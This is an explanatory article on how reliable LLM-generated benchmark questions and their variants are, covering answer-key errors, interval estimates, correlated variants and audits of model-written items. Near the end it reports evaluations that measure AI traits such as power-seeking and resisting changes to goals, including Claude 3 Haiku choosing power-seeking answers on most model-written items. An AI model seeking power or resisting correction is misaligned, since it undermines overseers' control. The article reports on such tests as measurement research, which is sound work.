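# Reliability of LLM-generated benchmark questions and of their paraphrased, reversed and adversarial variants

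## What a model-written test question is and when it is valid

A benchmark is a set of test questions that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question, or item, has a key, the answer counted as correct, and many items also list options to choose from. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now write many of these items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 43.3% used new items written by hand, 42.6% reused data from an earlier benchmark, and 31.2% used data generated by an LLM. The groups overlap because only a third of the benchmarks drew on a single source.

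Machine-written test material is older than chatbots. HellaSwag, a widely used test of common sense from 2019, presents the opening of a short everyday scene and four possible endings. The correct endings came from video descriptions and WikiHow articles, and an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones. Many variants in later research are based on HellaSwag items.

### Why developers generate items

Expert writers are expensive and, in some subjects, hard to find. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) lists shorter development time and scarce expert-written content among the reasons for generating items, but also raises doubts about the generated items' quality and validity. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their experiments with *SAGE*, a system that automatically rewrites existing items, cost about $284, compared with about $7,064 for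 the human annotation behind an earlier benchmark of the same kind. The comparison somewhat understates the cost of the automatic route, since they trained their system on the annotations that the $7,064 paid for.

Old tests also stop separating the best models. *HellaSwag* (2019) describes how quickly this happened to its predecessor, SWAG. When SWAG appeared in 2018, people scored 88% and the best models less than 60%, but a new model, BERT, soon passed 86%. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to the highest result so far and the differences between them could be noise. To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap, call the ratio R, and compute exp(−R²). A result near 1 means the models are indistinguishable, and 0.7 or more counts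 as high saturation, which 29 of 60 benchmarks reached.

Akhtar and colleagues' count of saturated benchmarks depends on treating a test of n items as if it had only √n. On a test of 10,000 items where the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93%, the standard error is then about 3.4 points and the saturation index is 0.70. With all 10,000 items in the formula, the index would be close to zero. When they used the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. Their comparison of benchmarks is therefore less sensitive to this choice than the count is. The comparison also suggests that new items delay saturation only for a limited time, since 42.9% of the benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, against 54.5% of those older than five years.

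Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, is another reason to want new items, because it lets a model score well by recall. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software, partly for this reason. According to Akhtar and colleagues, scores on it increasingly reflected training exposure to the software projects in the test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* also reports an audit of the 27.6% of items that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those items, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had checks that rejected working solutions. OpenAI had built this version to remove faulty items from the original, so such items are not limited to model-written tests.

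### How the items come about

A developer can give a written specification to the generator, the model that writes the items. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used "domain cards", structured summaries that list a subject's subfields, typical terms and any limits on language or images. Its prompts set quotas for subfield, difficulty and format, and required an answer and a short explanation with every item. The generators produced 16,669 items in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. With this method, the answer key comes from the generator's own knowledge and has no outside support until somebody checks it.

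Generating questions from a source document provides some of that support. CTIBench, a 2024 test of knowledge about cyber threats, takes its multiple-choice questions from the field's standards and frameworks. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) extends the idea to a general procedure that follows the conceptual structure of reference sources, so that others can verify what the test covers. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) uses professional guidelines in three fields to generate questions at different levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of mental tasks from recall to creation. A checker can compare each answer key with the source text, but the generator may still misread the document, and the test can cover no more than the document does.

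Many developers instead start from an existing item, the seed item, and have a model change it according to a stated rule to produce a variant. The variant's key follows from the seed's key and the rule. This saves work, but the variant can also inherit the seed's faults. The approaches overlap in practice. The BenchBench prompts, for instance, contain snippets of existing items as examples, with an instruction not to copy them.

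### One item and its variants

A paraphrase rewords its seed but keeps the same meaning and key. A backward variant supplies the original answer or outcome, and the test-taker must find a condition that led to it. If the seed gives three pens at $2 each and the unknown is the total, the backward variant gives the $2 price and the $6 total, and the unknown is the number of pens. An adversarial variant is written to make models fail while remaining fair to a competent person. The BenchBench prompt includes this fairness requirement by specifying harder items that are "still precise and unambiguous".

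*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewrites HellaSwag questions using seven rules. One of its examples, about a woman and a barbell, has paraphrased, reversed and adversarial variants. The adversarial variants include a negated form and a form whose correct answer is "none of the above".

| Form | Prompt (abridged) | Key | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A lady walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole. The lady … | stands and lifts the weight over her head | pulls a rope attached to the barbell; swings and lands in her arms; pulls the barbell forward |
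| Paraphrase ("problem restatement") | A woman approaches a weightlifting bar, crouches and grasps the metal rod. The woman … | rises and hoists the barbell above her head | same as in the original |
| Backward ("reverse conversion") | The lady lifts the weight over her head. Which context is most likely? | She had walked to a barbell, bent down and grabbed the pole | openings at a squat rack, with a kettlebell and at a bench press |
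| Negated ("negative transformation") | The paraphrased opening, then: The lady will not … | swings and lands in her arms | adjust her grip and lift the weight; stands and lifts the weight over her head; bend her knees and lift the barbell |
| None of the above ("critical testing") | The original opening, but she has forgotten her gloves and postpones the workout. The lady … | None of the four other options | all four original endings |

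The rules differ in how much they leave to the generator. For the paraphrase, the generator rewords the opening and the right ending and leaves the wrong endings alone. For the backward variant, it must invent three false openings. For the negated form, it keeps the least plausible ending as the new right answer, makes the old right answer a wrong one, and adds two more endings that the woman might well choose.

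The negated example also has a grammatical flaw. After "will not", the endings that begin with "bend" and "adjust" are grammatical, but the key, which begins with "swings", is not. A model that favours the most fluent sentence would get the item wrong whether or not it understood negation. The opening is also reworded, so a wrong answer could be due to either the negation or the rewording.

### When a variant is valid

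A valid test question tests what it is meant to test, has a correct answer key and has only one defensible answer. In *SAGE*, Li and colleagues turned this into three conditions that every variant must meet, after studying which HellaSwag-Pro variants the human annotators had accepted and rejected.

**A variant follows the rule for its type.** It must also test the same knowledge as the seed. One of the SAGE examples breaks this condition, although Li and colleagues present it as a success. In the seed, three people want to raise capital by selling shares to the public, and the correct answer is that they should form a corporation. In the paraphrase, they want to attract investors "by offering equity shares", with no mention of the public. A paraphrase must keep the seed's meaning, and this one leaves out the detail that determined the answer.

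**Its key is correct.** In another barbell variant from HellaSwag-Pro, the woman changes her mind and does something other than lift the barbell. The caption marks "swings and lands in her arms" as correct, but "pulls the barbell forward" makes far more sense. The mistake may be only in the caption, which marks the first option as correct for every form of the item, including the one whose key has to be "none of the above".

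**Its answer is unique.** The backward barbell item may not meet this condition. One of the openings marked wrong has a woman swinging a kettlebell between her legs, and lifters do go from that movement to raising the weight overhead. The prompt mentions only "the weight", so the kettlebell opening could reasonably count as a second right answer.

A variant scores 1 or 0 on each condition, and its validity is the product of these scores, so a single failure makes it invalid. Small failure rates add up. If 95% of variants met each of the three conditions and the failures were independent, about 86% would be valid.

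### Accuracy, reliability, validity and difficulty

An item can meet the last two conditions, a correct key and a unique answer, and still measure the wrong thing. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set, and compared a sample of its judgments with those of human annotators. Gemini marked only 1.1% of items as having a wrong key and 8.0% as having several correct options. When the researchers deleted the opening of the scene and gave models only the endings, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same.

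That figure includes wrong choices that stayed wrong, so accuracy without the opening is more informative. Among models from 2024 and 2025 that saw all four endings together but no opening, Qwen 2.5 32B chose correctly on about 70% of items and OLMo 2 32B on about half, while guessing would give 25%. This is probably because 85.1% of the items had implausible wrong endings. The answer key is accurate on such items, but a correct answer is weak evidence that the model understood the scene.

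Reliability is the degree to which a repeated measurement would agree with the first. The repetition may use the same items or a fresh sample of similar ones. With a fresh sample, agreement depends heavily on the number of items. A score of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way on 240 items, and about 2 points on 2,400. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

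A score can be reliable without measuring what its users think it measures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while leaving out much of what it is meant to cover. For example, researchers often score HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each ending. This involves no randomness, so a second run gives essentially the same result. Yet Chizhov and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024, got 72% of items right when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when it was not. The score therefore seems to measure a preference for length as well as common sense.

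Validity in this wider sense applies to the interpretation of a score. Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which the score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. In their example, developers who want to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning give a model the grade-school word problems in GSM8K and count exact matches with the key. Even if every item is valid, the conclusion can be too broad. In a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score would not show that a model can handle large numbers. One check is to see which other tests a score correlates with. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that if a mathematics benchmark correlates no better with another mathematics benchmark than with geography trivia, it is hard to maintain that either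 of the two mathematics benchmarks measures mathematics in particular.

Difficulty is how often the models or people tested get an item wrong. Zheng and colleagues report the share who get it right, so a higher number in their results means an easier item. A difficult item may be a flawed one. If the barbell item really had "swings and lands in her arms" as its key, sensible test-takers would choose another ending and be marked wrong, so the item would look very difficult. An item that every model answers correctly can be valid, but it cannot help rank them.

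Two further measures describe how items and tests sort models. Discrimination is how strongly success on one item goes with success on the rest of the test. Zheng and colleagues compute it as a correlation across models. A negative value means that weaker models do better on the item than stronger ones, which is a reason to suspect an error in the answer key. Ranking agreement is how similarly two tests order the same models. It is usually measured with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that the tests order alike minus the share they order differently, and ranges from −1 to 1. Five models form ten pairs, so if the tests disagree about one pair, tau is 0.8. A high value does not establish that either test is valid, since two tests that both reward choosing long endings could rank the models identically.

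## How wrong answer keys distort scores, and what a checked sample can show

When an item has a wrong key, the benchmark marks a right answer as wrong. A set of variants can therefore lower a model's score simply by containing more wrong keys than the seed items do. A short formula gives the size of this effect. Let a be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of items it would get right if every key were correct. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, and w the chance that the model's answer matches a wrong key. The measured score m is then

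m = (1 − e)a + ew

The first term covers items with correct keys, and the second covers items with wrong keys, where the model earns credit only by giving the same wrong answer as the key. On a word problem with a numerical answer, w is usually close to zero because many wrong answers are possible. It is higher on a four-option item, and higher still for a model that tends to make the same errors as the generator that wrote the key. The formula assumes that wrong keys are unrelated to difficulty, so the model is right equally often on items with correct and wrong keys.

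### A drop in score with no loss of ability

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 95% on both the seed items and their variants, and never matches a wrong key. If 2% of the seed items have wrong keys, it scores 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%, on them. If 8% of the variants have wrong keys, it scores 0.92 × 0.95, or 87.4%. The score drops by 5.7 points although the model's true accuracy is the same. Of the 12.6 points it loses on the variants, 7.6 come from correct answers marked wrong.

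Error rates of this size occur in real benchmarks. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave items from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every item that at least one model got wrong. In most of the benchmarks, faulty items accounted for more than half of the models' failures. Of 600 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and SVAMP, they removed 53 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise badly written, and corrected the keys of only four. The true number of faults may be higher, since they did not inspect items on which every model's answer matched the key. The formula can cover badly written items too, if w is the chance that the model picks the reading the key assumes.

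A much larger false drop may explain a well-known result. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K items into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. For another set, NoOp, they also added a statement that was not supposed to affect the answer, and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Faulty items alone could produce a drop that large if about a third of the NoOp items had a key that GPT-4o never matched, or if about 70% had a key that it matched half the time.

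The NoOp items are not public, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write similar ones. GPT-5.5 then removed every item whose added statement might reasonably change the answer. One rejected statement reclassified three of a basketball player's three-pointers as two-pointers. On the unfiltered items, scores fell about as far as in the original study. On the remaining 117 of 945 items, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and no loss was distinguishable from zero. This is evidence that ambiguous additions can cause such a drop, but it does not prove that they caused the original one, because the items are new.

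### Wrong keys on hard items, and the order of models

Generators probably make more mistakes on hard items than on easy ones, which breaks the formula's assumption. The loss of score is then e(h − w), where h is the model's true accuracy on the items with wrong keys. Suppose a test has 80 easy and 20 hard items, and eight of the 100 have wrong keys that no model matches. A strong model that knows the answers to all the easy items and 15 of the hard ones has a true accuracy of 95%. Its expected score is 87.4% if the wrong keys are spread evenly, and 89% if they are all on hard items. A weak model that knows 48 of the easy answers and two of the hard ones has a true accuracy of 50%. Its expected score is 46% if the wrong keys are spread evenly, and about 49% if they are all on hard items, because it would have got most of those items wrong anyway.

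Wrong keys on hard items therefore narrow the gap between strong and weak models and can even reverse their order. When wrong keys are spread evenly and no model's answers match them, every score is multiplied by 1 − e and the order stays the same. The table shows two ways the order can change, again with eight wrong keys in 100 items.

| Wrong keys | Score of model A (true accuracy 95%) | Score of model B (true accuracy 90%) |
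|---|---|---|
| Fall evenly, and neither model matches them | 87.4% | 82.8% |
| Fall evenly, and B matches 70% of them | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| Fall only on items that A gets right and B gets wrong, and neither model matches them | 87% | 90% |

B could match so many wrong keys if it or a closely related model wrote the items. In the last row, A's extra knowledge lowers its score, because A gives the right answer on exactly the items where the key is wrong.

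### What a checked sample can establish

To correct a score for wrong keys, a developer needs to know e, and usually estimates it by having people check a random sample. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. Even if all 16 items in a sample are valid, about one in five items in the whole test could be faulty. The lower end of the 95% interval for the share of valid items is about 79%, because if 79% of all items were valid, a random sample of 16 would still contain no faulty item about 2.5% of the time, the conventional cut-off at each end of a 95% interval.

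If n checked items contain no faults, the 95% upper bound on the share of faulty items is about 3/n. This rule of three comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the fault rate p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred faultless checks give an upper bound of about 3%, and a developer needs about 150 to lower it to 2%. The rule allows a 5% chance of a lucky sample instead of 2.5%, so it is slightly less strict than the calculation for 16 items.

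The rule also applies to model failures. If the added statement had caused none of a model's failures on the 117 audited NoOp items, the true loss could still be about 2.5 points. The audit is good evidence against a drop of 30 points, but it cannot rule out a drop of 2 or 3.

If checkers find 85 of 100 sampled items valid, the 95% interval for the share of valid items runs from about 77% to 91%. This is a Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend for small samples. The more common method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an observed share p. If all 16 items in a sample pass, this standard error is zero, and the method gives 100% with no uncertainty. Even with 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5%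 of the time. The lower bound of 79% for 16 items comes from the so-called exact method, which is a little too cautious. Wilson's method gives 81%.

A sample of 100 is still too small to settle the false-drop example. If checkers find eight faulty items among 100 variants, the interval for e runs from about 4% to 15%. If the model never matches a wrong key, its true accuracy is its score divided by 1 − e. For a score of 87.4%, true accuracy is then between 91% and the maximum of 100%. That range includes the model's true accuracy of 95% on the seeds, so the check cannot show whether the model did better or worse on the variants.

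Inspecting every item that the model failed is often a better use of the checkers' time, and it is close to what Vendrow and colleagues did. If a model scores 87.4% on 1,000 variants, its 126 failures include every right answer that the benchmark marked as wrong. This method does not find wrong keys that the model matched, so it can only raise the score. A fair comparison with the seed items requires inspecting the model's failures on those items too.

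All these intervals also assume that the checkers' verdicts are correct. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, two models audited the added statements. GPT-5.5 accepted 12% as irrelevant, while Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 36%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With 945 items, the interval around each figure is only 2 or 3 points either way, but the figures are 24 points apart. Checking more items would narrow the intervals but wouldn't close this gap, because the auditors applied different standards. The main conclusion held, since neither auditor's selection showed a clear drop in scores, but the share of valid items remains very uncertain.

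Checkers can also agree and be wrong. If they notice only half of all faults, a sample in which all 16 items pass shows that at least 59% of the items are valid, not 79%. A useful check therefore reports the verdicts each checker gave before any discussion, how often the checkers disagreed, and who decided the disputed items.

### Why variants of one seed are not independent

A model that can solve one variant of a word problem can usually solve the others, so the usual formulas are wrong to treat ten variants as ten separate pieces of evidence. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the consequences by simulating many 100-item GSM-Symbolic tests of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The standard deviation of scores across tests was 2.7 points when each item came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the items were ten variants each of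 ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals did not widen to reflect this, and contained the true score in only 51% of the ten-template tests.

The standard correction for correlated variants is the design effect, 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of variants per seed and ρ is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same seed. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic. At that correlation, ten variants per template give a design effect of 7.7, so 100 items provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. A score of 60% on 240 independent items has a 6-point margin of error, which grows to about 13 points if the items are six variants each of 40 seeds.

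The penalty depends on how alike the related items are. On SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project form a group, the correlation within groups was only about 0.04. Translations are more like paraphrases than those tasks are. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points when he treated the versions of each problem as a group.

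The same issue affects checks of validity, since variants inherit the faults of their seeds. Suppose the 100 checked items, 85 of them valid, consisted of five variants from each of 20 seeds, and verdicts on variants of the same seed had a correlation of 0.5. The sample would then be only as informative as about 33 independent items, and the interval for the share of valid items would widen from 77–91% to about 69–93%. Checking one variant from each of 100 seeds would give a more precise estimate.

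A comparison between seeds and variants should also pair each seed with its variants. The simplest method is to average the model's results on each seed's variants and subtract its result on the seed itself. The mean of these differences is the estimated change in score, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of seeds. The method accounts for the grouping of variants, because each seed contributes only one difference. It also cancels out much of the variation in difficulty, because each seed is compared only with its own variants.

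Suppose a model answers 1,000 seed questions and one variant of each. It gets 77 items right only in the seed version and 20 right only in the variant, for a net loss of 5.7 points. The paired margin of error is about 1.9 points, while a comparison that ignored the pairing would give 2.6. By either method the loss is far too large to be chance, but it may still be due entirely to wrong answer keys, because a significance test cannot detect faulty items.

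To compare two models on the same variants, Miller combines pairing and grouping in one formula:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) )

n is the number of items, d_ic is the difference between the two models' scores on item i of group c, and d̄ is the average difference. The sums cover all pairs of items in the same group, including each item paired with itself. If the differences within a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, provides paired and grouped comparisons of this kind.

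### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

In their main comparison, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on the 100 original items and the 5,000 variants, without the added statements. Most models scored lower on the variants, and their scores varied noticeably across the 50 sets of 100 variants. The researchers took this as evidence that language models match familiar patterns rather than reason formally.

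Scores would vary between the sets by chance even if a model's ability never changed. A model with an 80% chance of success on each item would produce scores with a standard deviation of 4 points on sets of 100. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* compared the published results with this kind of calculation and found that the scores varied slightly less than chance would predict. This is probably because every set used the same 100 templates, which removed part of the usual variation in difficulty.

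The ICLR Blogposts analysis also tested whether the drop in scores was statistically significant. Of the 25 models, 21 showed no significant difference between originals and variants, three did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Only total scores were available, so the test could not pair variants with their originals and had to treat all items as independent. A joint test of seven models from different families gave weak evidence of a general decline, with a p-value of 0.047 for the largest model of each family and 0.078 for the smallest.

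Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models for *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, so they had the item-level results that this analysis lacked. Their statistical model gave each template its own difficulty, and they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole templates 2,000 times. The change was significant for eight of the 20 models before correction for the number of tests. With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance.

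The result does not rule out a decline in the other 12 models. A score of 80% on 100 original items has a margin of error of about 8 points. Pairing reduces the uncertainty in the comparison, but a loss of 2 or 3 points could still easily go unnoticed. More variants per template would not help much, because the main limit is the number of templates.

Both reanalyses also found that the variants often contain larger numbers, which is a simpler explanation for part of the drop. One original item had 62 toys, but its template drew the number from between 100 and 500, so it could not reproduce the original. ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, would get all three sums in this item right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the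 whole test, although one template cannot represent all 100.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers were larger across the whole dataset. After they adjusted for this, the drop remained significant for four of the eight models. For the other four, harder arithmetic alone may explain the drop. Even if the variants' answer keys are all correct, a variant with harder sums does not test quite the same thing as its seed. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and dated from the original study, so we can infer little from the results about the leading models of 2026.

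### Why right answers get worse the second time

Many studies of variants select the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form, then count how many of the variants it gets wrong. Because of regression to the mean, this count is above zero even when the change of wording has no effect. Some of the original correct answers were lucky, and that luck does not carry over to the variants.

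Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on each of 500 items and a 50% chance on each of another 500. On the first run it gets about 700 right, 450 from the first group and 250 from the second. If it then answers those same 700 items again, with no change to the wording, it gets about 530 right, so almost a quarter of its right answers are now wrong. It also gets right about 170 of the 300 items it first failed, so its overall score is still about 70%. A researcher who looked only at the first 700 would report a serious loss of reliability.

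To control for this, the researcher selects items on the first run, then gives the model both the variant and the original wording again, under the same settings. Only the difference between the two losses is due to the variant. In the example, if the model lost 30% of its right answers on a paraphrase and 24% on the repeat, the paraphrase would account for 6 percentage points. Comparing average scores over all items also avoids the problem.

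Repeating a run cannot serve as a control if the model always gives the same answer to the same text. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this setup in *Same Question, Different Answers* and measured how often a right answer to the original question became wrong for most of its paraphrases. Selection can still distort this count, because the original is only one of many possible wordings and may happen to suit the model. A suitable control would choose one paraphrase at random, select the items the model gets right in that wording, and count the losses on the other wordings. If the losses are similar, the original wording is not special. Faghih and colleagues found changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the small model Qwen3 1.7B had the same accuracy on the original wording as by majority vote over the wordings, yet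 the two verdicts differed on 23% of the items.

Repeated sampling makes the effect easier to see. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) had successive versions of two small models answer 2,000 items ten times each. Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 items that Llama 3 had nearly always got right, and better on none of them. It improved on 163 items that Llama 3 had nearly always got wrong, and did worse on none. Part of this pattern follows from the method. Cacioli excluded items that both versions always got right or always got wrong, so an item that Llama 3 had never solved could stay in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 solved it at least once.

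To see how much change chance would produce, Cacioli randomly swapped the version labels many times. More items got worse between the two Llama versions than chance would explain, but the number for a similar pair of Qwen models was within the range expected from chance. Single runs were a poor guide to individual items. Of the 329 items whose result changed between single runs of the two Llama versions, a quarter showed no reliable change over ten samples.

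Regression to the mean also matters when developers choose test items. The makers of ImageNet-v2, a new version of an image-recognition test, selected photographs that matched the original ones in how many annotators agreed with the label, but models scored 11.7 points lower on the new test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this gap to luck in the selection. The new photographs came from a pool with less clear images, and only about ten annotators had judged each one, so some unclear images got high agreement by chance. When 40 new annotators judged each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the original test and 80.7% for the new one. After correction for this bias, only 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

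Developers who keep only the variants that pass a noisy check face the same problem, since some faulty variants pass by luck. If they judge the final set by the same verdicts they used to select it, it will look better than it is. To get an unbiased estimate, they need people who did not see those verdicts to check the final set again.

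## What people find when they inspect model-written questions

### Crowdworkers and questions about character

Some of the earliest large checks of model-written items involved tests of behaviour, not knowledge. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2023), Perez, Ringer and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic generated 133 tests, each for one chatbot trait, such as agreeableness, support for gun rights or a desire for power. A language model wrote statements that a person with the trait would agree with, and others that such a person would reject. The test asks a chatbot whether it would say each statement, and the answer key gives the response that shows the trait.

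The generator wrote 5,000 questions for each of the two answers. A second model kept at most 500 per answer, choosing those whose answer key it was most confident about, so the crowdworkers saw only the top tenth or so. They judged every question in 11 of the tests and 100 questions from each of the other 122, with three workers per question.

At least two of the three workers chose the key's answer on 95.5% of the items (95.7% in the paper's introduction). Fleiss's kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.875. A majority called the right answer ambiguous on 5.5% of items, and at least one worker did so on 16.5%. The workers' average rating of how well each item tested its trait was 4.4 out of 5.

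A correct key is easier to produce for this kind of test than for a test of knowledge. For one test, the generator wrote statements that a person who "shares beliefs with Derek Parfit", a British philosopher, would accept or reject. Many of the statements to reject were like "I support slavery". The key is correct and unambiguous, but almost everybody would reject the statement, so the item cannot measure agreement with Parfit. Perez and colleagues also expected models to write poor tests of facts they do not know, so the 95.5% does not apply to knowledge questions.

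A model wrote 3,000 sentences for a test of gender bias, and each had to meet several grammatical requirements. Human raters found that 97–100% of the sentences met each of five criteria. If 97% met each criterion and the failures were independent, about 86% would meet all five.

### The same trait, measured with two sets of questions

Perez and colleagues made another 16 tests about risks from advanced AI, such as whether a model wants power or would resist changes to its goals. These items are longer and have two written answer options. Crowdworkers wrote a parallel set for each test from similar instructions, and other workers judged 100 items from each set. The human-written items scored slightly higher, with correct answer keys on 97% of items compared with 93% for the model-written ones, and average relevance ratings of 4.39 and 4.13 out of 5, respectively.

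In 2024 another group of researchers gave both the human-written and model-written sets to newer models and got very different results. If both sets measured the same trait equally well, a model should show the trait about as often on each. The two rates differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written items and 88% of the model-written ones. The difference between the two sets was statistically significant for 14 of the 16 tests.

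Wrong keys can explain little of this gap. On a two-option item, a wrong key can only swap one answer for the other, so a 7% rate of wrong keys can move a score by at most 7 points, and a 3% rate by at most 3. At those average rates, wrong keys could separate the two scores by at most 10 points, far less than the 63 points for Haiku.

The researchers then converted each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For the power-seeking test, a straight boundary separated human-written from model-written items with 99% accuracy. The two groups seemed to differ in formality, readability, realism and subject matter. Yet the researchers found it hard to tell the two groups apart when they read items at random.

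They also wrote new items with 2024 models, and for one version they told the generator to cover the topics in the human-written set. The gap in the models' answers shrank to 2 or 3 points, and the boundary's accuracy fell to 70%. Topic and style therefore probably caused much of the original gap, although the change of generator may also have helped narrow it. These results don't show which set represented Haiku more accurately. The human-written items also had faults, and an AI judge gave them a lower average quality score (7.2 out of 10) than the model-written items (8.1).

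### Students check questions against their sources

Questions with a source document allow a stricter check, because the checker can look up the answer. *LiveCLKTBench* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that learns a fact in one language can use it in another. The test needed facts no model had seen, so GPT-4o-mini wrote four-option questions from documents about recent films, songs and sports matches. A verifier model checked each question against its document and discarded any that broke the rules.

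Three students then checked all the questions about a random fifth of the films, songs and matches. A question failed if it was unrelated to the document, was too general, had an answer that could not be confirmed from the document, or had an answer key that the document contradicted. Guo and colleagues discarded the 1.2% of questions on which the three students did not all agree. Of the rest, 95.2% passed.

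Discarding disputed items can make a test look better than it is, because people tend to disagree about the doubtful ones. If a share k of the items remains and a share p of those pass, the pass rate for the whole sample lies between kp, if every discarded item was bad, and kp + (1 − k), if every one was good. Here the range is only 94.1% to 95.3%. The published percentages fit a sample of 84 items, with one discarded and 79 of the other 83 passing. If the students had disagreed more often, discarding 20% of the sample and passing 95.2% of the rest, the true rate could have been as low as 76%.

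The small sample is a bigger source of uncertainty. For 79 passes out of 83, the 95% interval runs from about 88% to 98%, and it would be wider if it accounted for several questions sharing each document.

The students' criteria also don't cover whether a second option could be right or whether a reader could guess the answer without the document. One published example is about the recurring theme in a song's lyrics, and its options are love and longing, resilience, escape from fame, and dreams of freedom. This seems to be a question of interpretation, which the instructions to the generator had ruled out.

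### Specialists review exam questions in medicine

Medical teachers need many new questions for every examination, so they have a practical reason to audit model-written ones. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 questions by GPT-4o with 100 by a panel of 26 experts, all written for a Hong Kong examination in emergency medicine. The model and the panel received the same sample questions and writing guides. Six specialists, who knew which questions came from the model, reviewed both sets independently and then met to settle their differences.

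| Fault | GPT-4o (100 questions) | Human experts (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 4 |
| No correct answer, or several | 11 | 1 |
| Logical clue to the answer | 6 | 0 |
| Word from the question repeated in the correct answer | 6 | 0 |
| Ambiguous or unclear question text | 3 | 15 |
| Unnecessary information in the question | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong level for the examination | 14 | 1 |
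| Irrelevant to emergency medicine | 6 | 0 |
| Spelling or grammar | 0 | 24 |

Law and colleagues counted similar numbers of writing flaws in the model's set (37) and the experts' set (35), but the model's flaws more often affected the answer, while the experts' were mostly untidy wording. Eleven of the model's questions had no correct answer or more than one, compared with one of the experts' questions, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's set also had more factual errors, 6 against 4, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The reviewers were not blinded, so they may have searched the model's questions harder.

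A newer model does not clearly remove the problem. In *Large Language Models for the National Radiological Technologist Licensure Examination in Japan* (Ito, Ishibashi et al., 2025), OpenAI's o3 wrote 192 questions after correctly answering 92.5% of the text-only questions in the official examination. Teachers with at least five years' experience rated o3's questions from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (ready to use). The average ratings were 4.73 for coverage of the subject, 4.18 for factual accuracy and 3.92 for wording.

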